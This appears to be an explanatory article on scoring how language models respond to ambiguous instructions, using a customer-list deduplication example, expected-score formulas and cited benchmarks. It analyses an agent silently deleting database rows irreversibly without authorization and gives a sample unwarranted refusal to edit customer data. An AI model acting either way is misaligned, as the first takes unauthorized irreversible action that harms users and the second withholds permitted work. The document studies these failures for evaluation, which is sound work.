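# Scoring clarifying questions and answers that cover several readings of an instruction

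## What a model can do with an instruction that has two readings

An instruction is ambiguous when people can understand it in more than one way and those ways lead to different correct responses. Each of these ways is a *reading*. Interpretations that lead to the same response count as one reading. The *literal reading* is what the words of the instruction mean on their own, and the *intended reading* is what the person who gave the instruction wants done. The two are usually the same.

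People often leave things out of their instructions to language models. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, ran a classifier over 600 random queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It marked more than 23% of them as lacking at least one important factor on which the answer might depend. This figure is a rough estimate, because the classifier was itself a language model, and a query can lack such a factor without having two readings. How often the literal and intended readings differ depends on the material. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, analyzed 150 examples by hand and attributed 8% of the ambiguities in a set of factual questions to this difference, but 56% of those in a set of sentence pairs, where figures of speech are common. One of the factual questions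 asked for the real name of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film. Read literally, it asks for the character's full name, but the user may well have wanted the name of the actress.

### The running example

Suppose someone writes: "Remove the duplicates from the customer list." The list has six rows.

| Row | Name | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna Meyer | 555 0142 |
| 2 | Anna Meyer | 555 0142 |
| 3 | Ana Meyer | 555 0142 |
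| 4 | Thomas Okafor | 555 0178 |
| 5 | Tom Okafor | 555 0178 |
| 6 | Priya Nair | 555 0163 |

The wording of the instruction doesn't show which of two readings is intended. On the literal reading, a duplicate is a row that matches another in every field, so the model removes only row 2 and five rows remain. On the intended reading, a duplicate is any further record of the same person, whatever the spelling, so the model removes rows 2, 3 and 5 and three customers remain.

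*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports a closely related case. Some agents took "clean up" to mean `dropna`, a command that deletes rows with missing values, and wrote the code without mentioning other possible meanings. This was the most common failure in tests that allow only one exchange.

In the example's chat setting, the user pastes the list into a conversation and the model returns a cleaned copy. The original is unchanged, so if the model guesses wrong, the user only has to ask again. In the agent setting, the model has access to the company's live database and deletes the rows itself. If it wrongly merges two people, a customer disappears from the records, possibly for good.

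### Six responses to one instruction

The table gives a sample of each response in the chat setting.

| Response | Sample |
|---|---|
| Silent commitment to the literal reading | "Done. I removed 1 duplicate; 5 rows remain." |
| Silent commitment to the intended reading | "Done. I removed 3 duplicates; 3 rows remain." |
| Stated assumption | "I counted records of the same person as duplicates even where the spelling differs. 3 rows remain." |
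| Multi-reading answer | "If only identical rows count, 5 remain (list A). If different spellings of the same person count too, 3 remain (list B)." |
| Clarifying question | "Should I remove only identical rows, or also records of the same person under different spellings?" |
| Refusal | "I can't edit lists that contain customer data." |

A *silent commitment* follows one reading without mentioning any other. The two samples differ by a couple of digits, and a user with six thousand rows instead of six could not easily tell which one they had received. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes replying to the literal content of a message as a recurring failure of deployed models. The failure appeared in three of the six models tested, although all six represented the sender's goal internally. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) links literal readings of "some" and "or" to thinking modes, in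 which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and warns that users may get answers that are technically correct but miss the point.

With a *stated assumption*, the model also follows one reading, but tells the user which one. The work may be identical to that of a silent commitment, but the user can see the assumption and object to it. In the agent setting, the value of this depends on timing, because a user who learns of the assumption after the deletion can't prevent it.

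A *multi-reading answer* gives a separate result for each of two or more readings. This is easy in a chat but awkward when the instruction is to delete rows from a database, because a row cannot be both kept and deleted. The model can at most prepare two lists of rows to delete and wait for the user to choose. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) covers a milder form of this problem, in which a model must turn requests into database queries. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the paper gives one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers, each preceded by a line that explains the reading. A single query that blended the two readings would not work, but both queries can be run because they only look up data.

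A *hedged answer* does not settle on one reading of the instruction. Multi-reading answers are hedged answers, and so are answers that name a second reading without choosing, such as "Duplicates might mean identical rows or the same person entered twice, so it depends on your purpose."

A *clarifying question* asks which reading the user has in mind, before the model does the work or continues it. A model that refuses doesn't do the work or find out which reading the user meant. Its refusal may also be unrelated to the readings. For example, *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instructs models to abstain only when a question is clear but they don't know the answer, and to ask for clarification only when the user can fill the gap.

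When models aren't told that an instruction is ambiguous, they usually pick one reading and act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models typically answered more than 95% of the questions, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Newer models behave much the same way. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on three sets of ambiguous requests without hinting that they were ambiguous. Both models usually attempted a solution immediately, and made between 0.81 and 1.17 wrong assumptions per conversation.

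Silence does not prove that a model missed the second reading. When Su and Cardie asked the same models whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time. Part of that success arose because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with labels. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, sorted the reports of three research agents, systems that search and write at length, into Ask, Assume and Unaware. Unaware was the most frequent label for every agent. These categories usefully separate stated assumptions from silent commitments, but "silent" is a safer label than "Unaware" because it describes what an evaluator can observe.

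### What a test needs in order to score them

A *test item* consists of an instruction and any other input the model receives, which here is the six rows. The *answer key* holds the correct result for each reading, which for this item is a five-row list under the literal reading and a three-row list under the intended one. The simplest test compares the model's output with the key and records "literal" or "intended".

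Such a record fits little besides the two silent commitments. A response that states its assumption gets the same entry as one that commits silently, so the data omit the sentence that would have alerted the user. An answer that covers both readings matches both entries in the key, while a clarifying question or a refusal matches neither. An evaluator with only two categories therefore has to discard these responses, count them as failures, or assign them to a category where they do not belong.

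A key with only one answer does worse. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, gives every item both an intended answer and a default answer, which fits the reading people assume when they cannot ask, so the same outputs can be graded against each. (A default reading need not be the literal one, but the scoring problem is the same.) With retrieved documents, GPT-4o scored 37.0% against the default answers and 12.1% against the intended ones. When models could ask questions, the order reversed, and GPT-5 scored 12.1% against the default answers and 20.2% against the intended ones. Human annotators who saw only the question and the passage wrote down the default answer as correct 66% of the time, which suggests why an ordinary key would contain only that answer. The scores are low throughout, so the items must be hard for other reasons as well, but comparing grades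 on identical outputs isolates the effect of the key.

When there are thousands of responses to sort into six categories, researchers usually use a *judge model*, a language model that reads each response and follows written instructions to assign it a category or mark it right or wrong. The judge used by Wen and colleagues receives the query and the agent's full response, picks one of three labels and supports it with a short quotation or paraphrase. A judge's labels need to be checked against human labels. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) did this for 400 responses to questions about photographs and found 98.5% agreement. That is reassuring for short answers about pictures, but less so for long reports, where borderline responses are more common.

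The value of a clarifying question depends on the reply, so the evaluator needs something to supply one. A *simulated user* is a program, usually a language model given the intended reading, that replies to the tested model's questions. In the running example, the intended reading is that different spellings count. If the tested model asks about spelling, the simulated user answers "yes, those too", and the evaluator checks whether the tested model then returns the three-row list. If the tested model returns the five-row list without asking, some simulated users object. Prompts printed in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) have the simulated user decide whether an answer fits the intended reading and, if not, write one sentence that points towards that reading without giving the answer away.

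Language models that play the user can invent wishes or reveal more than they were asked. Dutta and colleagues therefore restrict theirs to a fixed list of preferences for each item. If a question concerns none of them, the simulated user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment". This is somewhat unrealistic, since real users answer less consistently, but it lets two models be tested with the same user.

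Multi-reading answers need yet another kind of score, since they can be incomplete or padded. *Precision* is the share of the results in a response that match a reading in the key. *Recall* is the share of the readings in the key that the response covers. *F1* combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model returns three lists for the customer item: the five-row list, the three-row list, and a third that drops everyone with more than one record, leaving only Priya Nair. The key contains only the first two lists, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/2 = 1, and F1 is 0.8. A model that silently commits to the literal reading has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2, and an F1 of about 0.67. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot earn a high score by listing every reading it can think of or by giving only one safe reading.

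### Two lines of research

The simulated user and the coverage score come from different lines of research. Work on asking clarifying questions developed in web search. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) introduced Qulac, a collection of over 10,000 questions and replies. It covers 198 search topics and 762 more specific needs within them, since two people who type "dinosaur" might want different pages. Asking one question raised the accuracy of the top search result by over 170% when an idealised system could pick the best question. ClariQ, a public challenge described in *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020), followed a year later. It labelled each request from 1 to 4 for how much clarification it needed, so systems had to judge when to ask as well as what to ask. ClariQ also added unambiguous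 topics, according to *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022), which used both collections to train an early simulated user.

Work on answers that cover several readings began with factual questions. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) had annotators look for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, and found more than half of the questions ambiguous. A question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, for instance, could refer to its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November. Min and colleagues contrast this task with asking clarifying questions, which they think prolong a search that a complete answer could end at once. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the lists of answers with paragraph-long ones for 6,316 of these questions. A good answer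 to "Who ruled France in 1830?" names both rulers and explains that a revolution replaced one with the other.

For some years, one group of researchers scored questions and another scored coverage, and neither score measured whether asking was better than covering. Zhang and Choi brought the two lines of work closer in 2023 by using AmbigQA's questions, which were built for coverage, to study when to ask. Direct comparisons are more recent. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) let one model choose between a guess, an answer to several readings and a question, with a penalty for each question and each word of the answer. Jang and Kim go further and assign each of their items an expected response: a direct answer where the context makes the meaning clear, a list where two or three readings are plausible, and a question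 where there are too many to list.

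## Working out which response is best on an item

Comparing a guess, a question and a two-list answer requires a common scale, usually the *expected score*. To calculate it, the evaluator lists the possible outcomes of a response, gives each one a value, multiplies each value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The response with the highest expected score is best, and it can change with the setting even when the instruction's wording stays the same.

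### A formula for each response

Let a correct result be worth 1, no result 0, and a wrong result that the user relies on −L, where L is the loss it causes. Let p be the probability, judged from what the model can see, that the likelier reading is the intended one. The evaluator knows the intended reading from the answer key, but the best response has to be the best choice without that knowledge, so a guess on poor odds is a bad choice even if it happens to be right.

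A silent commitment to the likelier reading is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p:

silent commitment = p − (1 − p)L

A clarifying question leads to a correct result if the reply settles the matter, less the question cost c:

clarifying question = 1 − c

A multi-reading answer contains the correct result, but the user has to read more to find it, which costs b:

multi-reading answer = 1 − b

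A stated assumption costs the user a little reading time, r, and offers a chance to catch a mistake. If the model chose the wrong reading, the user notices with probability d and gets the correct result after a repair that costs e. Otherwise the user relies on the wrong result, as after a silent commitment:

stated assumption = p + (1 − p)[d(1 − e) − (1 − d)L] − r

The question beats the silent commitment when 1 − c is larger than p − (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives a simple threshold:

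c < (1 − p)(1 + L)

Here 1 − p is how often the guess would be wrong, and 1 + L is the difference in score between a right result and a wrong one. Their product is the average loss from guessing rather than knowing the answer, and a question is worth asking if its penalty is smaller than that. By the same reasoning, an assumption is worth stating if the penalty r for stating it is smaller than (1 − p)d(1 − e + L).

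### The customer list in a chat

Suppose p = 0.8 for the reading in which different spellings of the same person's name count as duplicates. Let L = 1, c = 0.15, b = 0.1, d = 0.7, e = 0.2 and r = 0.02. The silent commitment scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60. The stated assumption scores 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 1) − 0.02 = 0.832. The clarifying question scores 0.85. The multi-reading answer scores highest, at 0.90, so the model should return both lists.

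Asking the question isn't the best response, even though its penalty of 0.15 is well below the threshold of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. That threshold is only for choosing between asking and silently committing to one reading. The model can also return both lists, which scores 0.90, so a reply to the question can add at most 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, less than the penalty. Asking on this item therefore counts as over-asking, although it would have been sensible if the model could return only one list.

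The table shows how the scores change with p.

| Response | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.97 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent commitment | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Stated assumption | 0.684 | 0.832 | 0.958 | 0.973 |
| Multi-reading answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Clarifying question | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

At p = 0.97 the stated assumption scores highest, because the second list would almost always waste the user's time. At p = 0.99 even the sentence that states the assumption isn't worth including, so the silent commitment scores highest. Each score is a straight line when plotted against p, so the best response can change only where two lines cross. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unasked, proves this for any set of actions whose scores are linear in a probability. Here the stated assumption overtakes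 the multi-reading answer at about p = 0.89, and the silent commitment overtakes the stated assumption at about p = 0.984.

The question never scores highest in this table because reading two short lists takes less effort than answering a question. With six thousand rows, or five readings instead of two, b would be higher. At b = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the question would have the highest score, 0.85.

### The live database

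In the agent setting, suppose that a wrong deletion is irreversible and carries a penalty of L = 10. The agent can only commit silently or ask a question, because a multi-reading answer is impossible and an assumption stated after the deletion comes too late. At p = 0.8, a silent commitment scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, which is worse than doing nothing, while the question still scores 0.85. A silent commitment scores higher than the question only when p exceeds 0.986, compared with 0.925 when L = 1.

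The two possible mistakes aren't equally harmful, which a single value of L doesn't capture. If the model merges spellings when the user wanted only identical rows removed, it may delete real customers. If it removes only row 2 when the user wanted more, two duplicates remain until someone deletes them. Suppose L is only 0.2 for the second mistake. Following the literal reading, which has a probability of 0.2, then scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04, far better than the −1.2 for merging. A model that can't ask should therefore follow the less likely reading. A model that can ask might delete row 2, which both readings require, and ask about rows 3 and 5.

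Even with a large L, the silent deletion beats the question again when p is high enough. At p = 0.99, it scores 0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89. Tang and colleagues argue that a large enough benefit should not be able to outweigh a lack of authorization. In their framework, the agent first discards every action that the user hasn't authorized and every action whose chance of severe loss exceeds a fixed tolerance, then compares the scores of the rest. With a tolerance of 0.5%, a 1% risk of deleting real customers rules out the silent deletion regardless of its score. The evaluator of an item with an irreversible step has to decide whether the penalty or Tang and colleagues' filter applies, because they can give different best responses.

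### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early program that made this kind of comparison. The program, LookOut, watched a person read email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to make calendar appointments. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut used this estimate to choose whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in its best guess.

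Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, since the user either has the goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. The expected values of acting and of not acting are two straight lines, and they cross at a threshold probability that he called p*. Call the benefit of acting when the user has the goal the gain, and the damage from acting when the user doesn't the harm. Setting his two lines equal gives:

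p* = harm / (harm + gain)

In the customer example the gain is 1 and the harm is L, so p* = L/(1 + L). This makes p* 0.5 in the chat and about 0.91 in the database. A model that couldn't ask should leave the database unchanged if the probability is below p*.

Asking belongs between acting and doing nothing. LookOut acted when the user very likely wanted to schedule something and asked when this was less certain. It did nothing when the user probably didn't want to schedule anything, because even a question would have been a nuisance. But someone who writes "Remove the duplicates" certainly wants something done, so doing nothing is rarely the best response to an explicit instruction.

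Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program was uncertain. If LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Deleting only row 2 follows the same principle.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that Horvitz's model leaves out the possibility that the user doesn't reply in time. LookOut was built for a user sitting at the screen. Choosing between acting and asking is harder when waiting itself causes problems. An agent that asks about rows 3 and 5 at midnight may hold up the work until morning, in which case c should include the delay.

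### Replies that leave doubt

The score 1 − c assumes that the user's reply settles the matter. Sometimes it doesn't. The user may not know, or may leave the choice to the model, as the simulated user of Dutta and colleagues sometimes does. Let s be the probability that the reply settles the matter, and let V be the score of the best response other than asking. If the reply is useless, the model falls back on that response and has still paid for the question:

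clarifying question = s + (1 − s)V − c

Asking is better than the alternative when s(1 − V) is greater than c. If the only alternative in the chat is a silent commitment, V is 0.60 and s must exceed 0.375. In the database, the model can do nothing instead, so V is 0 and s only needs to exceed 0.15. A question with an even chance of failing can therefore be worth asking when the stakes are high.

A misleading reply is worse than a useless one. The user may misunderstand the question, or the model may misunderstand the reply. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, studied agents that remember their users' preferences and must decide whether a new statement is a real change of mind. They prove that asking beats any rule that doesn't ask when the cost of the question plus the error rate of the reply is below the lowest error rate achievable without asking. Their cost is in units of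 error, so c has to be divided by 1 + L. If ε is the chance that the reply points to the wrong reading, the condition becomes:

c/(1 + L) + ε < 1 − p

In the chat, with a silent commitment as the alternative, this means that ε must be below 0.125.

### The value of information

Each formula so far covers one particular kind of reply. *Value of information* is a general rule for any question and any set of possible actions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace it to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* of 1961 and apply it to language models. The calculation has six steps:

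1. List the possible readings and give each a probability.
2. For each available action, multiply its value under each reading by the probability of that reading, and add up the results. The highest total is the value of acting now.
3. For a candidate question, list the possible replies and estimate how likely each one is.
4. For each reply, update the probabilities of the readings and repeat step 2. This gives the value of the best action after that reply.
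5. Average these values, using the probabilities of the replies as weights. The average minus the value of acting now is the value of the question.
6. Subtract the question cost. Ask the question with the highest positive remainder, then start again with the updated probabilities. If no remainder is positive, act.

The database example shows why step 4 matters. If the loss is still L = 10 for either mistake and 10% of replies point to the wrong reading, the best action without asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0. With probability 0.74, the reply is that different spellings count. This raises the probability of that reading from 0.8 to about 0.97, and deleting rows 2, 3 and 5 is then worth about 0.70. With probability 0.26, the reply is that only identical rows count. The literal reading then has a probability of only about 0.69, so either deletion is too risky and the best action is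 to do nothing. The value of the question is 0.74 × 0.70, or about 0.52, which leaves 0.37 after subtracting the penalty for asking. An agent that followed every reply would score −0.25, because it would delete the wrong rows one time in ten. Asking is therefore worthwhile here only if the agent does nothing when told that only identical rows count.

A question is worth nothing if every reply would lead to the same action. One example is a question about row 2, which the model removes on either reading. This can be true even when the reply carries information. Suppose the model in the chat can only return one list without comment, and it asks whether someone typed the records by hand. A yes has probability 2/3 and would raise the probability that different spellings count to 0.9, while a no would lower it to 0.6. Either way, that reading remains the likelier one, so the model returns the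 three-row list. Its expected scores after the two replies are 0.80 and 0.20, and their weighted average is 0.60, the same as its expected score without asking.

A measure that rewards only reducing uncertainty would favor this question. *Expected information gain* is the average fall in entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the readings. For the question about typing, it is small but positive, at about 0.09 bits. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) uses expected information gain to decide which questions and suggestions an agent should consider first. This is a reasonable way to narrow down a long list of candidates, but it can't determine whether a question is worth the user's time. The agent built by Hossain and colleagues avoids part of the problem by asking when it is uncertain about what to do rather than about what is true, but it uses the same threshold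 for trivial and serious decisions.

Tang and colleagues add two qualifications. A reply can be valuable because it grants permission, even if the agent was already sure what the user wanted. A question can also be polite or reassuring, which the calculation leaves out. An evaluator who wants to credit such effects has to value them separately.

The six steps consider one question at a time. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2013) explains, in its account of an automated receptionist, that an exact calculation would cover every possible sequence of questions and replies, and it describes looking one question ahead as a reasonable approximation. This approximation can fail when two questions are useful only together. Suppose that deletion is safe only if the agent knows both that different spellings count and that relatives don't share phone numbers. If neither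 reply alone is enough, each question has a calculated value of zero and the agent asks neither.

### A test with language models

Dong and colleagues wrote a program that follows the six steps using a language model. The model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, proposes questions with a limited set of replies, and predicts how the user would reply in each case. The program then does the arithmetic and subtracts a penalty for asking the question.

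Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In the second, it had to identify one of 15 diseases, and a correct guess earned 10 points. They combined these two domains into a task called mixed 20 Questions. In the third, the model saw five of a user's earlier choices and predicted which of three flights the user would prefer. The fourth was online shopping, where details such as size and color were removed from the request.

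The competing methods asked no questions, asked a fixed number, let the model decide whether to ask, or asked until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. On mixed 20 Questions with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 with the GPT model, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. These scores are consistent with totals over ten animal games and one diagnosis.

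The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds. In the same condition, a competitor with a fixed allowance of 20 questions scored 14.40. When the penalty for asking questions rose to 0.05, it scored 6.00 and the value-of-information method scored 9.07. The method's advantage is that it needs no retuning when the penalty changes. The tables also show a competitor ahead in at least five conditions. Three of the gaps are small, so they are presumably counted as ties in the figure of 18.

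The two large gaps occurred with Gemini 2.5 Flash when the penalty per question was high. At a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, below the 0 that Dong and colleagues list for asking nothing. With accurate probabilities, the rule can't do worse on average than asking nothing, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model's estimates must therefore have been wrong. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

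Two of their examples show why confidence is a poor guide to when to stop asking questions. In a diagnosis, the model was 90% confident in the wrong disease after nine questions, so a 90% threshold would have ended the conversation. The method continued because the estimated value of another question was 0.70, above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, and it reached a different diagnosis after 13 questions. In an animal game, it stopped after eight questions, at only 55% confidence, because the estimated value of another question did not exceed the penalty. It correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold method asked nine more questions and gave the same answer.

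### Training a model to choose

Dong and colleagues gave their model two choices, to ask or to act. Berant and colleagues added the multi-reading answer and trained their model with this reward for each conversation:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words the final answer shares with the correct one. The reward deducts α points for a question (0, 2 or 20) and β points for each word (0.1, 0.7 or 5). The model's input included both values. Asking a question increases the expected reward if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. Covering several readings does so if it raises expected accuracy by more than the deduction for the extra words. The reward has no separate penalty for a wrong answer, so L in the earlier notation is 0.

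The training method is a form of *self-play*, in which one copy of a model plays the user and another the assistant. The assistant may ask one clarifying question, so there are four possible sequences: answer directly, cover several readings, ask and then answer, or ask and then cover several readings. For each item, Berant and colleagues generated 192 conversations per reading, with penalties chosen at random. For each combination of penalties, they found the sequence with the highest average reward across all readings, so that a lucky guess at one reading wouldn't make a sequence look better than it was. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence, and repeated the process with the improved assistant, for three rounds in total.

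The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on questions from AmbigQA and on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents that only the assistant can see. The table gives the average reward over all nine combinations of penalties.

| Strategy | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 1.32 | 26.73 | 42.44 | 56.91 |
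| Always ask, then answer | −9.59 | 8.86 | 45.48 | 46.90 |
| Always cover several readings | −46.48 | −25.40 | −21.39 | −4.04 |
| Always ask, then cover several | −50.61 | −35.26 | −16.18 | −22.25 |
| Trained policy | 6.63 | 31.36 | 54.32 | 65.70 |
| Best sequence in hindsight | 15.81 | 42.05 | 65.24 | 70.95 |

The trained policy beat every fixed strategy on both sets. It asked a clarifying question on about 40% of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 26% of the clear ones. On PACIFIC, it asked on 43% of the ambiguous questions and 21% of the clear ones. Some of the improvement came from better answers rather than better choices of response. A version of the model trained only to answer directly scored 30.99 on the clear AmbigQA questions, almost as much as the full policy, and 3.64 on the ambiguous ones.

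Answers that cover several readings earn very low rewards because the scoring deducts 5 points per word. A 15-word answer loses 75 points whether or not it is right. The result is therefore little evidence of how such answers would score if the length penalty were small.

Asking first is worthwhile when it raises accuracy by more than the penalty for asking. On ambiguous PACIFIC questions, it raised accuracy from 52.25 to 62.70, a gain of about 10 points. The average penalty for a question was about 7, so asking was worthwhile overall, though it wouldn't have been at a penalty of 20. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the gain was only 2 points. The model has to answer these from memory, and it often doesn't know the answer even when the reading is clear.

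The simple formulas assume that a model which knows the reading gets the result right. Suppose instead that it does so only with probability a, and that the wrong reading never leads to a correct result. Asking is then worthwhile only if c < a(1 − p)(1 + L). With the chat values and a = 0.35, the right-hand side is 0.14, so a question with c = 0.15 is no longer worth asking. The best response can therefore differ between a strong model and a weak one. An evaluator who wants a single standard for all models can set a to 1, so that the standard depends only on the item.

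Berant and colleagues also checked whether larger models respond to prices without special training. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly asked more often as the price rose, in 24% of conversations when questions were free, 34% when they cost 2 points and 50% when they cost 20. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the price rose, dropping from 34% to 22%, but gave multi-reading answers more than half the time even at the highest price per word. In the work of Dong and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked about half as many questions in the animal game when the price rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Besides using a different task, Dong and colleagues had the model only estimate probabilities and used a program to compare the result with the price, while Berant and colleagues left the whole comparison to the model.

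### Are all readings equally likely?

Berant and colleagues assumed that every reading of a question was equally likely when they averaged across readings. AmbigQA lists the readings of a question but not how often people mean each one, and the ambiguous questions in their development set have close to three readings on average. Treating the readings as equally likely makes any guess look worse than it is, because p falls to about a third.

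An example from their instructions to the model shows the effect. Someone asks when the first Harry Potter came out in the US, which could mean the book or the film. If both are equally likely, a one-word guess has an expected accuracy of 50. If the scoring subtracts 10 points for a question and 1 for each word of the answer, guessing scores 50 − 1 = 49, asking scores 100 − 10 − 1 = 89, and a 15-word answer that covers both scores 85, so the model should ask. If 95% of people who ask this mean the film, however, guessing scores 95 − 1 = 94 and becomes the best response. A policy trained on the equal split would learn to ask a question that 19 out of 20 users would find unnecessary.

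The assumption also affects what the model learns to say when it guesses. The training data include the best conversation for every reading, so a direct answer based on an obscure reading counts as much as one based on the reading most people have in mind.

The readings of a real instruction are often not equally likely, as the FinInteract annotators' preference for the default answer suggests. Equal weights still have some merit when nobody has data on how often users mean each reading, because they keep a policy from ignoring users who mean something unusual. Berant and colleagues also removed questions that a model did not judge ambiguous, which probably eliminated some far-fetched readings.

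An evaluator can check whether the assumption matters by recalculating the scores with different values of p. For the customer list in the chat, the multi-reading answer is best for every p from 0.5 to about 0.89, so two annotators who estimate p at 0.6 and 0.8 would still choose the same response. If the true value is 0.97, assuming 0.5 leads to the wrong choice and lowers the score by about 0.06 points. Near a value of p where two responses tie for best, a small error in p can change which one is chosen, but their scores are almost equal there, so the evaluator can accept either as correct.

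## Setting the cost of a question, a longer answer and a wrong guess

The scores for the customer list in the chat depended on penalties that nobody could infer from the instruction: 0.15 points for a question, 0.1 for a second list and 1 for a wrong guess. With other penalties, a different response would have scored highest. An evaluator can base the penalties on measurements of users' time, studies of what users prefer or the rules that developers publish for their models, or can score each item under a range of penalties instead of one set.

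### Measuring the user's time

Suppose the user would need ten minutes to remove the duplicates by hand. A correct result saves those ten minutes, so let one point stand for ten minutes. If the user spends 30 seconds reading and answering a question and another minute getting back to what they were doing, the cost of the question is 0.15. A minute spent on the second list has a cost of 0.1, and a wrong list that takes ten minutes to fix gives L = 1. These are the values from the chat example.

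On this scale, the penalty for a question depends on the size of the job. If cleaning the list by hand would take ten hours, the penalty for the same 90 seconds is only 0.0025 points. For a job worth one minute, it is 1.5 points, more than the result is worth. A test that mixes short and long jobs but deducts 0.15 for every question therefore penalizes questions too much on long jobs and too little on short ones.

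A question's quality matters as much as its length. "Should I also remove records of the same person under different spellings?" needs only a yes or a no, while "What do you mean by duplicates?" requires the user to define the term, and the reply may still leave rows 3 and 5 unclear. Suppose the first question costs 0.15 and settles the matter 95% of the time, while the second costs 0.25 and settles it 70% of the time. If the only alternative is a silent commitment worth 0.60, the first question scores 0.83 and the second scores 0.63, which is barely better than guessing.

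Timing only the user's reply also leaves out the interruption. Tang and colleagues set one cost for interrupting the user and another for asking. Someone who has just typed a request into a chat is waiting for the answer, so a question hardly interrupts them. Someone who has handed a job to an agent and turned to other work has to stop, remember what the job was, and later find their place again. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites two older experiments. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that the outcome of a task depends on when the interruption comes, and Mark and colleagues (2008) measured what people need to recover from a badly timed one. Such measurements belong in the question cost for an agent whose user is busy elsewhere, but not for a chat.

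Scoring the interruption and the reply separately also deducts fewer points when an agent groups its questions into one message, whereas a flat penalty per question deducts the same amount either way. If an interruption takes one minute and each reply takes 30 seconds, three questions asked at different moments take 4.5 minutes, a deduction of 0.45 points. The same three questions in one message take 2.5 minutes, a deduction of 0.25.

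Satisfaction ratings can capture irritation, which timing can't, but they are less useful for measuring the cost of a wrong guess. A user who receives a cleaned copy of six thousand rows may give it full marks without noticing that Tom and Thomas Okafor are both still in it. The model that guessed silently then loses no marks for its mistake, while a model that asked is marked down for the delay. For a similar reason, Tang and colleagues argue that how often users accept an agent's help is not enough to show how much good the agent does. Ratings are more reliable when users see the correct result before giving them.

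### What users prefer

Average times don't show the large differences between people. Berant and colleagues point out that some users dislike long answers and would rather have a conversation, while others want to avoid extra turns but accept them when they can't take in a long answer, for instance while driving. The simplest way to learn a preference is to let the user state it, in a setting or in an instruction such as "don't ask, just use your judgment". This respects the user's wishes, but people state such preferences in general terms, before they know which question will come up. Someone who is tired of questions about formatting may still want to be asked before an agent deletes customers.

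An evaluator can also infer the cost of a question, c, from whether users keep a tool's questions switched on. Asking is worthwhile only when c < (1 − p)(1 + L), so the users' choice puts a bound on c. Suppose a tool guesses the right reading 80% of the time, L is 1, and its users switch off its questions. If they judged the trade-off correctly, a question costs them more than 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If users of another tool keep the questions on even though it guesses right 95% of the time, a question costs them less than 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points.

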